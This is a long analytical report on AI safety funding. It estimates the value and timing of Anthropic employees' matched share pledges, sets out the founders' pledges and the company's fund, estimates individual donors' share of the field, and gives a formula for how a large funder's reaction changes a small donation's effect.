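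People can easily overestimate what these signatures are worth, because the pledge covers a tenth of income and most of the new money is wealth. An early employee with a salary of $400,000 and $20 million in shares would owe $40,000 a year on her salary. Under the wealth option at 2.5%, she would owe about $500,000 a year, and a tenth of everything she owns would be $2 million. Gains on shares she still holds add nothing to her income, but if she sold $4 million of them in one year and counted the proceeds as income, she would owe another $400,000 for that year.

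Madata repeats The Economist's estimate that three Anthropic co-founders' promise to give 10% comes to about $6 billion, a tenth of their wealth. KSL values the seven founders' separate promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, which implies holdings of about $20 billion each, or $60 billion for three. Under the ordinary pledge, however, the three would owe a tenth of their pay, plus a tenth of whatever they counted as income when they sold shares. The 80% promise is far larger, but Infobae notes that it is voluntary and revocable and has no timetable.

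It is uncertain whether the 10% Pledge changes how much such rich people give. Whitfield found no evidence that Giving What We Can had influenced members who recorded more than $1 million in donations a year, and he left them out of his estimates. In the 2025 evaluation, several donors at that level said it did affect how much they gave. Anthropic adds its own shares to those its employees donate, which gives them another reason to donate, so it will be hard to tell how much of their giving the pledge caused.

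## Donations by employees of AI and technology companies

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and at the most successful ones the shares are now worth far more than the salaries. Anthropic's employees matter most to AI safety funding because the company promised to match each share they donate with up to three of its own, and because it went public on 19 November 2026.

### How Anthropic's match works

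Anthropic employees may pledge part of the shares they receive as pay to charitable causes of their choice, and the company then adds more shares. Hürriyet Daily News reported before the listing that about half of the staff take part. With 5,300 employees, that is roughly 2,650 people.

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to donate, at a rate that depends on when they joined. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes the rates from plan documents filed with Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. In 2022 its job adverts offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. People who joined from 2025 on appear to get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter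 of theirs. Anthropic seems to have kept the old terms for those who had already pledged under them.

An employee with 100,000 shares who joined Anthropic in 2022 can pledge at most 50,000 of them. If she does, Anthropic adds 150,000, so her causes get 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in November. She gives up about $4.2 million. An employee with the same number of shares who joined in 2025 can pledge at most 25,000, and Anthropic adds another 25,000. His causes get about $4.2 million, and he gives up about $2.1 million. At Forethought's average of about $317,000 a post, her donation and the match would pay for 52 posts for a year, and his would pay for 13.

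The match comes in Class N stock, according to KSL. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class N shares carry no votes but otherwise have the same rights as the publicly traded Class A shares. They generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity that sells them should get about the market price. Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost, because the matching shares slightly reduce their portion of the company. For charities this is mostly new money, because these shares wouldn't have gone to charity without the pledge.

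Many of the shares will go first into donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Before a pledge pays for any work, the employee has to transfer the shares to the fund and later recommend a grant. US law sets no deadline for recommending the grant.

### Where the $23 billion and $53 billion figures come from

UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats an estimate from the technology news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic will add about $53 billion. The S-1 does not contain these totals. Anthropic disclosed that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. The size of the employees' own pledges has to be inferred from that figure, and the result depends on how many of the reserved shares are for people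 on the 3-to-1 terms.

TechCrunch's two totals are consistent if about 84% of the shares reserved for matching, or 462 million, are for early staff. At three matching shares for each pledged one, early staff would have pledged 154 million shares. Newer staff would have pledged 88 million, matched one for one by the other 88 million reserved shares. The combined 242 million pledged shares would be worth $23 billion at $95, roughly where the stock traded early on its first day. At the $83 offer price, they would be worth $20 billion and the 550 million matching shares about $46 billion.

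The match figure is firmer than the pledge total because Anthropic counted the matching shares itself. The pledge total depends heavily on the 84% figure. If every reserved share were for early staff, employees would have pledged only 183 million shares, or $15 billion at the offer price. If half were for newer staff, they would have pledged 367 million shares, or $30 billion.

Spread over 2,650 people, 242 million shares come to about 91,000 each, or $7.6 million. A typical pledge must be far smaller, because a small group holds most of the stock. Early staff pledged 154 million shares, and the company's 3-to-1 match adds 462 million, so they decide where 78% of the combined total goes. Anthropic had a little over 800 employees in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, so probably fewer than a thousand people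 have the 3-to-1 terms, even counting those who have left. A few dozen of them could direct more money each year than most foundations in the field.

### What could make the total smaller

The pledged and matching shares together come to about 792 million, so each $1 fall in the share price cuts their value by about $0.8 billion. Between the stock's opening at $111.50 on 19 November and its close at $87.64 on 23 November, the employees' pledges and the match fell from about $88 billion to $69 billion on paper. Anthropic's business is growing quickly, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) describes investors who worry about an AI bubble, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had dropped more than 11% since early October. If the stock fell to half its offer price, the pledges and match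 would be worth about $33 billion.

Some employees may also not donate everything they pledged. For each share an early employee keeps, her causes lose four, because they also lose the match. If early staff dropped a tenth of their pledges, charities would lose about 62 million shares, or $5 billion at the offer price. The match also gives early employees a good reason to keep their pledges, as long as they still care about the causes.

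Only 29% of Giving What We Can's members recorded a donation five years after signing the 10% Pledge, which is not encouraging. But those members have to decide to give again every year, while Anthropic employees may need to transfer their shares only once or twice, with help from a company programme. I expect lapses to be much rarer among these employees, but nobody has data yet.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out pledges made after 30 September, and the company was still hiring.

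### When employees can move their shares

Before the listing, employees could turn shares into cash only when the company arranged a sale. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. In February 2026, when it was valued at $380 billion, it opened a tender offer in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of stock in total. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many of them thought the company was worth more.

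Employees who kept their shares have so far gained by waiting. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, about 24 times its valuation in the 2025 buyback. The gain per share was smaller because the company had issued new shares in between. Employees who sold in 2025 to donate got money to nonprofits sooner, but much less than if they had waited.

In the listing itself, Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion. Most of the staff's own shares fall under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lays out the schedule in the prospectus, which releases shares in stages:

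- Up to 316 million shares became eligible for sale on the first trading day. They belong to employees, former employees, consultants, directors other than the founders, and some other shareholders.
- Four more releases follow between mid-December and early February, which brings the total to about 1.6 billion shares.
- Up to 1.7 billion more become eligible after Anthropic publishes its annual results, and further batches follow over the next ten weeks.
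- The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May 2027, whichever is earlier.

These are upper limits on what holders may sell, and the schedule comes from a version of the prospectus that planned a smaller offering. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring, although the first 1.6 billion shares are several times the number that staff have pledged. Both can be true, since an employee may be free to move a small part of their holding in December and most of it only in May. Some gifts may therefore arrive this winter, but a nonprofit planning its 2027 budget would be wise to assume that most of the money will come in the second half of the year at the earliest, and that a large part will still be in donor-advised funds at year's end.

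### The founders' pledges and the company's own fund

Headlines about Anthropic's charity often combine employees' shares with the 80% of their stakes that the seven founders have promised to give away and with the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to the company. Both sums are much bigger than the employees' shares and have little to do with ordinary donors. The values below use the $83 offer price.

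| | Shares | Value | Who picks the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | about 242 million (estimate) | $20 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match | over 550 million | $46 billion | The same employee |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' pledges | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder |

TechCrunch's widely quoted figure of $156 billion covers the first three rows at $95 a share and leaves out the founders. Anthropic has described roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the "public good". The four rows total nearly 18% of the shares that existed in June, so that claim looks about right only if one counts the founders' promises in full.

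Those promises are the least certain of the four, since the founders can revoke them and haven't settled who will receive the money. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates that the founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. The article's total is lower than $112 billion because it came out in October and used the price from the last private funding round. The founders also have to wait longest, with a lock-up of up to a year, although they may transfer up to 29% of their shares from about May. At least one of them plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

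Anthropic set up the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it chose a wholly owned company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

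Outsiders have had little to judge so far. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that the fund was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract" (*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Boston 25 News). Anthropic's examples are about workers and don't mention AI safety, much of which it funds internally. An AI safety nonprofit would be unwise to count on this fund.

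### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other technology companies

OpenAI was still preparing its own stock market listing in October 2026. Employees of a private company usually need its permission to transfer shares, even to a charity, so how much they can donate depends on the company's rules and how often it lets them sell. The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI's charitable stake, so the foundation's board will control much of the giving, whereas at Anthropic those decisions fall to a couple of thousand employees with different opinions.

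Google DeepMind's staff don't have to wait for a listing, because their employer belongs to Alphabet, which has been publicly traded since 2004. They can sell or donate shares once they own them outright, subject to the usual rules against insider trading. However, they won't see their shares suddenly jump in value because of a listing.

Many large technology companies match cash gifts one for one up to a yearly limit. With a $10,000 limit, an engineer who gives $100,000 gets $110,000 to her charities. If she instead pledged $100,000 of Anthropic shares, the charities would get $200,000 on the newer terms or $400,000 on the old ones. A cash match can double the gifts of someone who gives a few thousand dollars a year, but it adds little for someone who gives away a quarter of a large salary.

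Anthropic's 3-to-1 donation match seems to have closed to new hires around the start of 2025. Employees who join now get a lower match rate on a smaller share of their equity. They also receive that equity at a price that already reflects most of the company's growth, so the wealth of early employees is a poor guide to how much new hires could give.

There is little evidence about donors at other AI companies. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The count included three recruiters, who may have registered for other reasons, and registering for a conference doesn't show that someone donates. The figure is consistent, though, with the number of Anthropic staff who have signed the 10% Pledge.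 Engineers at other companies surely donate to AI safety too, but they are harder to count because they don't have a common programme.

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made a wider estimate in a May 2026 blog post. She calculated that the valuations of the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Her estimate, like TechCrunch's, starts from what people have said they will do.

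### What the employees want to fund

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money employees donate will go to organisations connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. These interviews are the most direct evidence available, but they don't show how employees would divide the money.

Charities outside AI safety expect a good deal of the money that AI company employees donate. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes philanthropies courting AI staff as donors and notes that effective altruists are particularly interested in causes other donors overlook, including wild animals. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had got to know a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new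 support for animal advocacy. GiveDirectly has raised money this year to build up its supply of mobile phones, which people need to receive its payments. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writings influenced many of these donors, hopes they will give to fight extreme poverty.

All of these people want the money, so their expectations are probably too high. Their expectations still show that AI safety groups have to compete with strong alternatives. An AI company employee who has been persuaded for ten years by arguments for giving to malaria or chicken welfare charities may keep giving to them. She may even feel that she already works on AI safety all day and want her donations to do something else.

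If employees direct a fifth of the $66 billion to AI safety and pay it out evenly over ten years, that comes to $1.3 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion that Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI in 2026. A twentieth would come to about $330 million a year, still more than Manifund's estimate for any other single funder. Both shares are hypothetical, but even the lower one would change the field, and the sum would be small only if the stock price collapsed or payouts were very slow.

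Donations from AI company employees may not make the field less dependent on a few decision-makers. Employees who become rich at 30 while working long hours don't have time to vet nonprofits. Transformer expects them to turn to advisers such as Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, though Astralis doesn't accept money from AI company employees. Shorb thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than those with employees. If most employees consult the same three or four advisers, nonprofits will have many more donors but will still have to convince the same people.

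Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to "play an overwhelmingly dominant role". Its role will depend largely on how many employees are willing to make some grants on their own.

### Whether they will fund critics of their employer

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous AI capabilities. The new version recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, then raised a difficulty on the forum LessWrong. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, he wrote, and "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. The publication Transformer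 gave as examples METR, which tests how well AI models work on their own, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

A reviewer that got 40% of its budget from Anthropic employees would have a conflict of interest even if no one told it what to write. Its staff would know that a damning report could lower Anthropic's share price, and therefore the value of the next year's gifts, as well as annoy the donors. The reviewer could limit how much it takes from the staff of any one company, or refuse such money altogether, as the Astralis Foundation does. But AI company employees are the biggest new source of money, so refusing their donations would mean giving up a lot of funding and relying even more on Coefficient Giving.

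Transformer also reported a broader worry that employees will favour groups whose work suits their employer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing the companies down, which critics see as motivated reasoning by someone whose company benefits from that approach. Transformer wrote that campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic stock.

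Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her complaint is about an existing grantmaker rather than donations by employees, but people cite the two together because Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have close ties. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer reported the accusation even though it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which it disclosed in the article.

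There are good replies to Elmore. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and his wife had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That addresses personal gain, although the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz has also given $10 million to MIRI, whose message is at least as unwelcome to Anthropic as that of PauseAI US, and a funder protecting the company's interests would have been unlikely to do that. A grantmaker can also reject PauseAI US because it thinks other groups would use the money better. Outsiders can't tell this from a rejection meant to please Anthropic, so Elmore's case proves little either way.

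If a strict new law halved Anthropic's share price, the early employee who pledged 50,000 of her 100,000 shares would lose about $2.1 million on the shares she kept. The causes she cares about would lose $8.3 million, because the match would lose value too. So even someone who doesn't care about her own wealth has a reason not to fund a campaign for that law while her pledge is still in stock.

An Anthropic employee's conflict of interest gets much weaker once her donor-advised fund has sold the shares she donated, because the fund's money no longer depends on what happens to Anthropic. She still has her own shares, her job and her colleagues to think about. A donor who wanted to lessen the conflict could ask the fund to sell the shares as soon as the lock-up allows, and wait until then to decide whether to fund any group that wants to restrict her employer.

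Some Anthropic employees will probably fund critics. They chose to work there partly because they think AI could be catastrophic, and they don't all agree with the company. Jacob Coxon quit over this. Critics also need far fewer supporters among 2,650 separate donors than on the board of one foundation. At the offer price, the average participant will have about $25 million to give, including the match. If one participant in a hundred gave 1% of that to groups like PauseAI US and MIRI, the groups would get about $6.5 million, slightly more than the goal of MIRI's fundraising drive last winter.

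## How much of AI safety funding comes from individual donors

Nobody publishes the share of AI safety funding that comes from individual donors, so any figure is an estimate. The share was probably around 3% in 2025, but it could have been anywhere from 1% to 12%. Gifts from AI company employees could raise it above half within a few years, or barely change it.

One way to estimate individual giving is to take everything AI safety nonprofits receive, subtract each grant that a known funder has announced, and count the rest as gifts from individuals. The other is to ask nonprofits and donation platforms how much individuals gave them and add up the answers.

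### Subtracting known grants

Subtracting known grants from a nonprofit's income can overstate how much individuals gave. If a nonprofit reports $5 million of income in its US tax filing and public grant lists show $4.2 million going to it, the remaining $800,000 could be 800 gifts of $1,000, one cheque from an anonymous billionaire, or a grant that a foundation hasn't listed yet. The filing won't show which, because the public version can leave out donors' names. Donor-advised funds cause the opposite error. Their money reaches the nonprofit in the name of the charity that runs the account, so an engineer's $20,000 can look like a grant from an institution.

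Subtraction doesn't work for the whole field, because the errors in the large figures exceed the amount being estimated. Coefficient Giving's public grant lists omit its $160 million grant to Resolution, according to Manifund. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for one of its funds fell by about $12 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Estimates of what Longview would move in 2026 dropped from $350 million in July to $200 million in November. That drop alone is larger than any plausible estimate of what individual donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

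Multi-year grants can also distort the estimate. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million. If the grant list puts all of it in 2025 and BlueDot's accounts spread it over three years, subtracting the listed grants from BlueDot's income gives too small a remainder in 2025 and too large a one afterwards.

Some money is also counted twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) sent $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, nearly a third of the $5.9 million the platform moved that year, and both AISTOF's and Manifund's totals include it. Regranting can also make an institution's money look like an individual's. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, which are listed under their names although the money came from other people.

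### Adding up what recipients report

Asking recipients avoids most of these errors, but few of them report individual and institutional donations separately. MIRI does, and reported $1.8 million from small donors in its last drive. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* is more typical. The principal supporters it lists are institutions, so a reader can't work out what individuals gave.

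Anonymous gifts can greatly change estimates of the share that comes from individual donors. When Lightcone Commons announced its first grant round in July, its list of funders included two people who were clearly individual donors, with about $300,000 between them, and two anonymous donors, one listed at $3 million or more and the other at $2 million or more. The round now looks likely to grant about $45 million. Individuals supplied 0.7% of that if the anonymous donors are billionaires, and about 12% if they aren't. The site has since removed the anonymous donors from its list, so outsiders can't be sure that they gave at all.

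Both methods miss most political gifts, because grant lists cover charities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports the company's gift to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. That gift is about as large as a mid-range estimate of everything individual donors gave to AI safety nonprofits in 2025. A count of grants would also miss an individual's donation to the same candidates.

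The most complete database is Trace, which Manifund launched in August. By November it held $3.5 billion of grants from more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. Its sources are mainly funders' grant lists, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. Jaan Tallinn and Jeff Kaufman are the only people named as sources. Manifund plans to accept suggestions from the public but had not started by late August. Where a funder reports nothing, Trace uses a guess. For example, its figure of $15 million for AISTOF's giving in 2025 is a guess, and it itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to that fund over the years. Trace is useful for finding out who paid for a particular group, but it contains very little information about individual donors as a whole.

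### Stephen McAleese's estimate

In 2023, Stephen McAleese published a detailed estimate of AI safety funding, which he updated in January 2025 with figures for 2024. He counted only research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. Earlier estimates he had collected put the field's total at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019.

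He analysed public grant databases for the large funders and used quick calculations for everyone else. Giving What We Can's members gave $22.7 million in 2021, and about a tenth of it went to charities concerned with the long-term future. He guessed that a little under half of that tenth, about $1 million a year, went to AI safety. He thought other individuals gave at least another $1 million. To estimate safety spending at four AI companies, he multiplied the size of their safety teams by typical salaries and roughly doubled the result to cover other costs, which gave about $32 million a year.

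A reader of the post then made a table for 2024 that totalled $189 million:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $30 million |
| AI companies | $30 million |
| UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce | $20 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $20 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, without Open Philanthropy's money | $2 million |
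| Nonlinear, a small funder, and its donors | $1 million |
| Giving What We Can | $1 million |

The last two rows of the table come closest to representing individual donors, and their $2 million is about 1% of the total. Adding the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million raises the share to about 2%. Including the fund is reasonable because about half of its 2022 income came from direct donations, though some of those donors may have been very rich.

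Both percentages depend heavily on the other entries in the table, so they can rise without individuals giving any more. Without the two governments and the AI companies, the total falls to $134 million and the $4 million becomes 3%. The reader also suspected that the Future of Life Institute would spend far less than $30 million. McAleese later put its spending at $5 million, which would raise the share to nearly 4%.

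McAleese's estimate of AI safety funding for 2024 was $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. It had no row for individual donors. They might appear only under Manifund ($1.5 million) and "other" ($1 million), together about 2% of the total.

He was also cautious about unusually large gifts. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, about 15 times his yearly figure for all of Giving What We Can's members. The same year, the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017 by his count. He left that donation off his chart. A few rich people can give more than thousands of ordinary donors, so an estimate for one year is a poor guide to the next.

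These percentages are out of date. Giving What We Can's community now records about three and a half times as much giving as in 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund has closed, and the large funders have grown much faster than either.

### The total in 2025 and 2026

The rows in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 sum consists mostly of plans and guesses, and even the 2025 sum is rough. It includes no figure for the Astralis Foundation, which had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and it omits the $7 million of grants that the Future of Life Institute lists for 2025.

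Other figures are too high because they include funders' spending on other work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 and found that 86% of about $34 million was for AI. This is about $29 million, compared with the $35 million in the bulletin. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for 2026 is also ambiguous. Across all its programmes, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September but paid out less than $200 million.

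The definition of AI safety funding affects the total more than any of these corrections. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models future funding from a 2025 baseline of $220 million for "strict AI safety". The bulletin counts security, policy and training, and its $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. The increase from McAleese's $111 million to $566 million a year later is therefore partly growth and partly a wider definition, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

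### A range for 2025

Individual donors' money reached AI safety in 2025 through four channels large enough to estimate.

| Money from individual donors | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can's community | $3.5 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| People donating on Manifund | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| MIRI's small donors | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
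| Clients of Longview and AISTOF who aren't billionaires | $0 | $7.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Total | $6 million | $19 million | $57 million |
| Share of all funding | 1% | 3% | 10% |

People in the Giving What We Can community record about $80 million in donations a year. The low estimate uses McAleese's old proportions, under which about 4% went to AI safety. The middle estimate assumes 10% and the high one 20%, because concern about AI has spread among these donors since 2021.

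The $5.9 million on Manifund's platform includes $1.75 million from AISTOF and about $2 million of regrants. Some of the remaining $2 million or so may also come from institutions. MIRI's fundraising drive ran into early 2026, but most of the giving season fell in 2025.

Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth row. Longview moved about $60 million in 2025 and AISTOF perhaps $15 million, but neither publishes its donors' wealth. The high column is based on half of that $75 million coming from people with less than a billion dollars, and the middle column on a tenth. A tenth seems closer to the truth. Longview's advisory clients give at least $1 million a year, and McAleese left Longview out of his estimate partly because he believed much of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

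The low total may still be slightly too high, because a pledge member's gift to MIRI could be counted in two rows. The high total leaves out gifts that people make directly to a nonprofit and don't record anywhere. If those gifts added $16 million, the share would rise to about 12%.

The share from individual donors also depends on where one draws the line between them and large funders. Tallinn gives tens of millions of dollars a year through a fund with its own staff, so he belongs with the large funders whatever his exact wealth. McAleese put his fortune at about $900 million, and counting him as an individual donor because that is just short of a billion would add about six percentage points to every column.

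The middle estimate of individual donors' share would be about 8% of PierreChuzeville's narrower $220 million total. That overstates their share, since a strict definition would also exclude some of the individual gifts.

### Why the share may have fallen in 2026

If total funding reaches $1.85 billion this year, individual donors would have to more than triple their giving to keep the same share. People who give through pledges and donation pages almost certainly haven't done that. Giving What We Can's membership grew by about 11% in 2025, and Manifund had moved $7 million this year by 1 November, compared with $5.9 million in all of 2025. The first three rows of the table made up about 2% of funding in the middle case for 2025. If that giving grows by 15%, its share would fall to 0.7% in 2026.

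The donors behind Longview, AISTOF and Astralis may have kept pace, because these three expect to move up to a combined $340 million. If a tenth of that comes from people who aren't billionaires, such donors' overall share of AI safety funding is about 2.5%. If half of it does, their share stays near 10%. If none does and pledge members still give only 4% to AI safety, their share is about 0.4%.

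### If AI company employees count

The estimates so far include AI company employees only where they already give through the same channels as everyone else. Anthropic's employees have pledged shares that, with the company's match, were worth about $76 billion at $95 a share, according to TechCrunch's estimate as reported by UA.News. Suppose donor-advised funds pay out 5% of that each year and a fifth of the payments go to AI safety:

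$76 billion × 5% × 20% = $760 million a year

If all other funding stayed at $1.85 billion, these employees would supply 29% of the new total. The 5% is the share of assets that US law makes private foundations pay out each year, so for donor-advised funds it is a convenient starting point rather than a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | Employee gifts to AI safety a year | Share of all funding |
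|---|---|---|
| None | $760 million | 29% |
| Employees donate half of what they pledged | $380 million | 17% |
| The stock falls to half its offer price | $330 million | 15% |
| Funds pay out 2% a year | $300 million | 14% |
| Funds pay out 10% a year | $1.5 billion | 45% |
| 5% of payments go to AI safety | $190 million | 9% |
| Half of payments go to AI safety | $1.9 billion | 51% |

If all four pessimistic changes happened, the employees would give about $17 million a year, less than the middle estimate for everyone else in 2025. If both optimistic changes happened, they would give $3.8 billion, or two-thirds of all funding. The share price matters less than what employees want to support and how fast they give the money away.

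The evidence on how quickly AI donors will give is mixed. In KSL's report, the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis expects them to feel more urgency than earlier tech donors, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. He also says that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Someone who thinks the next five years will decide how AI turns out has a strong reason to pay out more than 5% a year. But they may have little time to find good recipients, and giving a large sum to a weak project is no better than leaving it in an account.

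The answer also depends on whether Anthropic's match counts as individual giving. Employees choose where the matching money goes, but Anthropic's shareholders pay for it. If the match is treated as a company donation, leaving only the employees' own $23 billion, their share drops from 29% to about 9%. Including the match makes sense for measuring who decides where AI safety money goes, but not for measuring how much people gave up.

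### Why more money could still mean a small share

PierreChuzeville's model, published in July, can be used to check the assumption that all other funding stays constant. It includes only two new sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its base case, money available for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with about 54% from the founders and the rest from the foundation. If Anthropic's employees gave another $760 million, far more than individuals have given before, they would still supply only 10% of the total.

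The model estimates employees' holdings at either $10.9 billion or $60 billion, depending on the assumptions, but leaves them out of its yearly funding figures. If 5% of the holdings were donated each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, they would provide $109 million or $600 million a year. The listing has made the larger estimate look more realistic, since the pledges and the match are worth about $66 billion at the offer price.

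PierreChuzeville calls the result a scenario rather than a forecast, and it warrants caution. Both sources depend on AI companies' share prices, so one bad year for the industry could shrink both. The 2027 figure is also less than a quarter of what Manifund expects for 2026, which shows how narrow the model's definition is. The most useful part of the model is its assumption that the field could responsibly spend only $920 million of the $6.84 billion available in 2028. Donors' shares of the money given to AI safety could therefore differ widely from their shares of the money spent on it, depending on whose gifts are spent first.

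### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful data for 2025 would be a breakdown of the money that passes through Longview, AISTOF and Astralis by how much each donor gives. That money accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the low and high estimates, and the breakdown wouldn't have to name anyone. Astralis discloses more than the other two by saying that no single donor dominates, but it doesn't say how rich its donors are.

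Giving What We Can could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty by reporting AI safety as a separate cause. A few dozen of the largest AI safety nonprofits could also report how much they receive each year in gifts under $50,000, from $50,000 to $1 million, and above $1 million, with donor-advised funds listed separately. Most must already have these records, because they have to thank their donors.

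For the years after 2026, the most important figure is how many shares Anthropic's employees actually transfer. Anthropic's financial reports may show how many of the matching shares it has handed over, which would show how much of the pledged money has reached charitable accounts, but not where it went next. Daffy and the other account providers could publish the total they pay to AI safety groups each year without identifying any donor, and that figure would replace the two weakest assumptions in the $760 million calculation.

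## Whether a small donation adds money or replaces a large funder's

Many of the AI safety groups that take donations from the public also have a grant from Coefficient Giving. How much a donor adds by giving to one of them depends on how Coefficient responds. A short formula captures this:

V = c + d(c − m)

V is the good that one donated dollar does once the large funder has reacted to it. The good that another dollar does at the charity the donor chose is c, and the good that the large funder's last dollar does, meaning the least useful one it will spend, is m. The change in the large funder's gift to that charity for each dollar the donor gives is d, so d = −0.4 means that the funder gives 40 cents less.

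The charity ends up with 1 + d more dollars, which do c(1 + d) of good. The large funder has −d more dollars to spend elsewhere, which do −dm of good. Adding the two gives the formula.

Suppose that m = 1 and c = 1.5, so a dollar does 50% more good at the donor's chosen charity than the large funder's last dollar does. If the funder was going to fill the charity's whole funding gap anyway, it cuts its grant by a dollar for each dollar donated (d = −1), and V = 1. The charity gains nothing, and the donor has in effect given the dollar to the large funder. If the funder won't change its grant (d = 0), V = 1.5. If it matches each donated dollar with one of its own (d = +1), V = 2, because the two dollars do 3 units of good at the charity but the funder's dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere.

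Small donors face the same displacement as larger ones, though it is less visible. Funders tend to make grants in round numbers, so a $500 gift will usually leave a $2 million grant unchanged but will occasionally reduce it by much more than $500. If a funder that fills gaps rounds to the nearest $50,000, the gift has about a 1% chance of reducing the grant by $50,000, an average reduction of $500.

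### Todd's argument that small donors can match large ones

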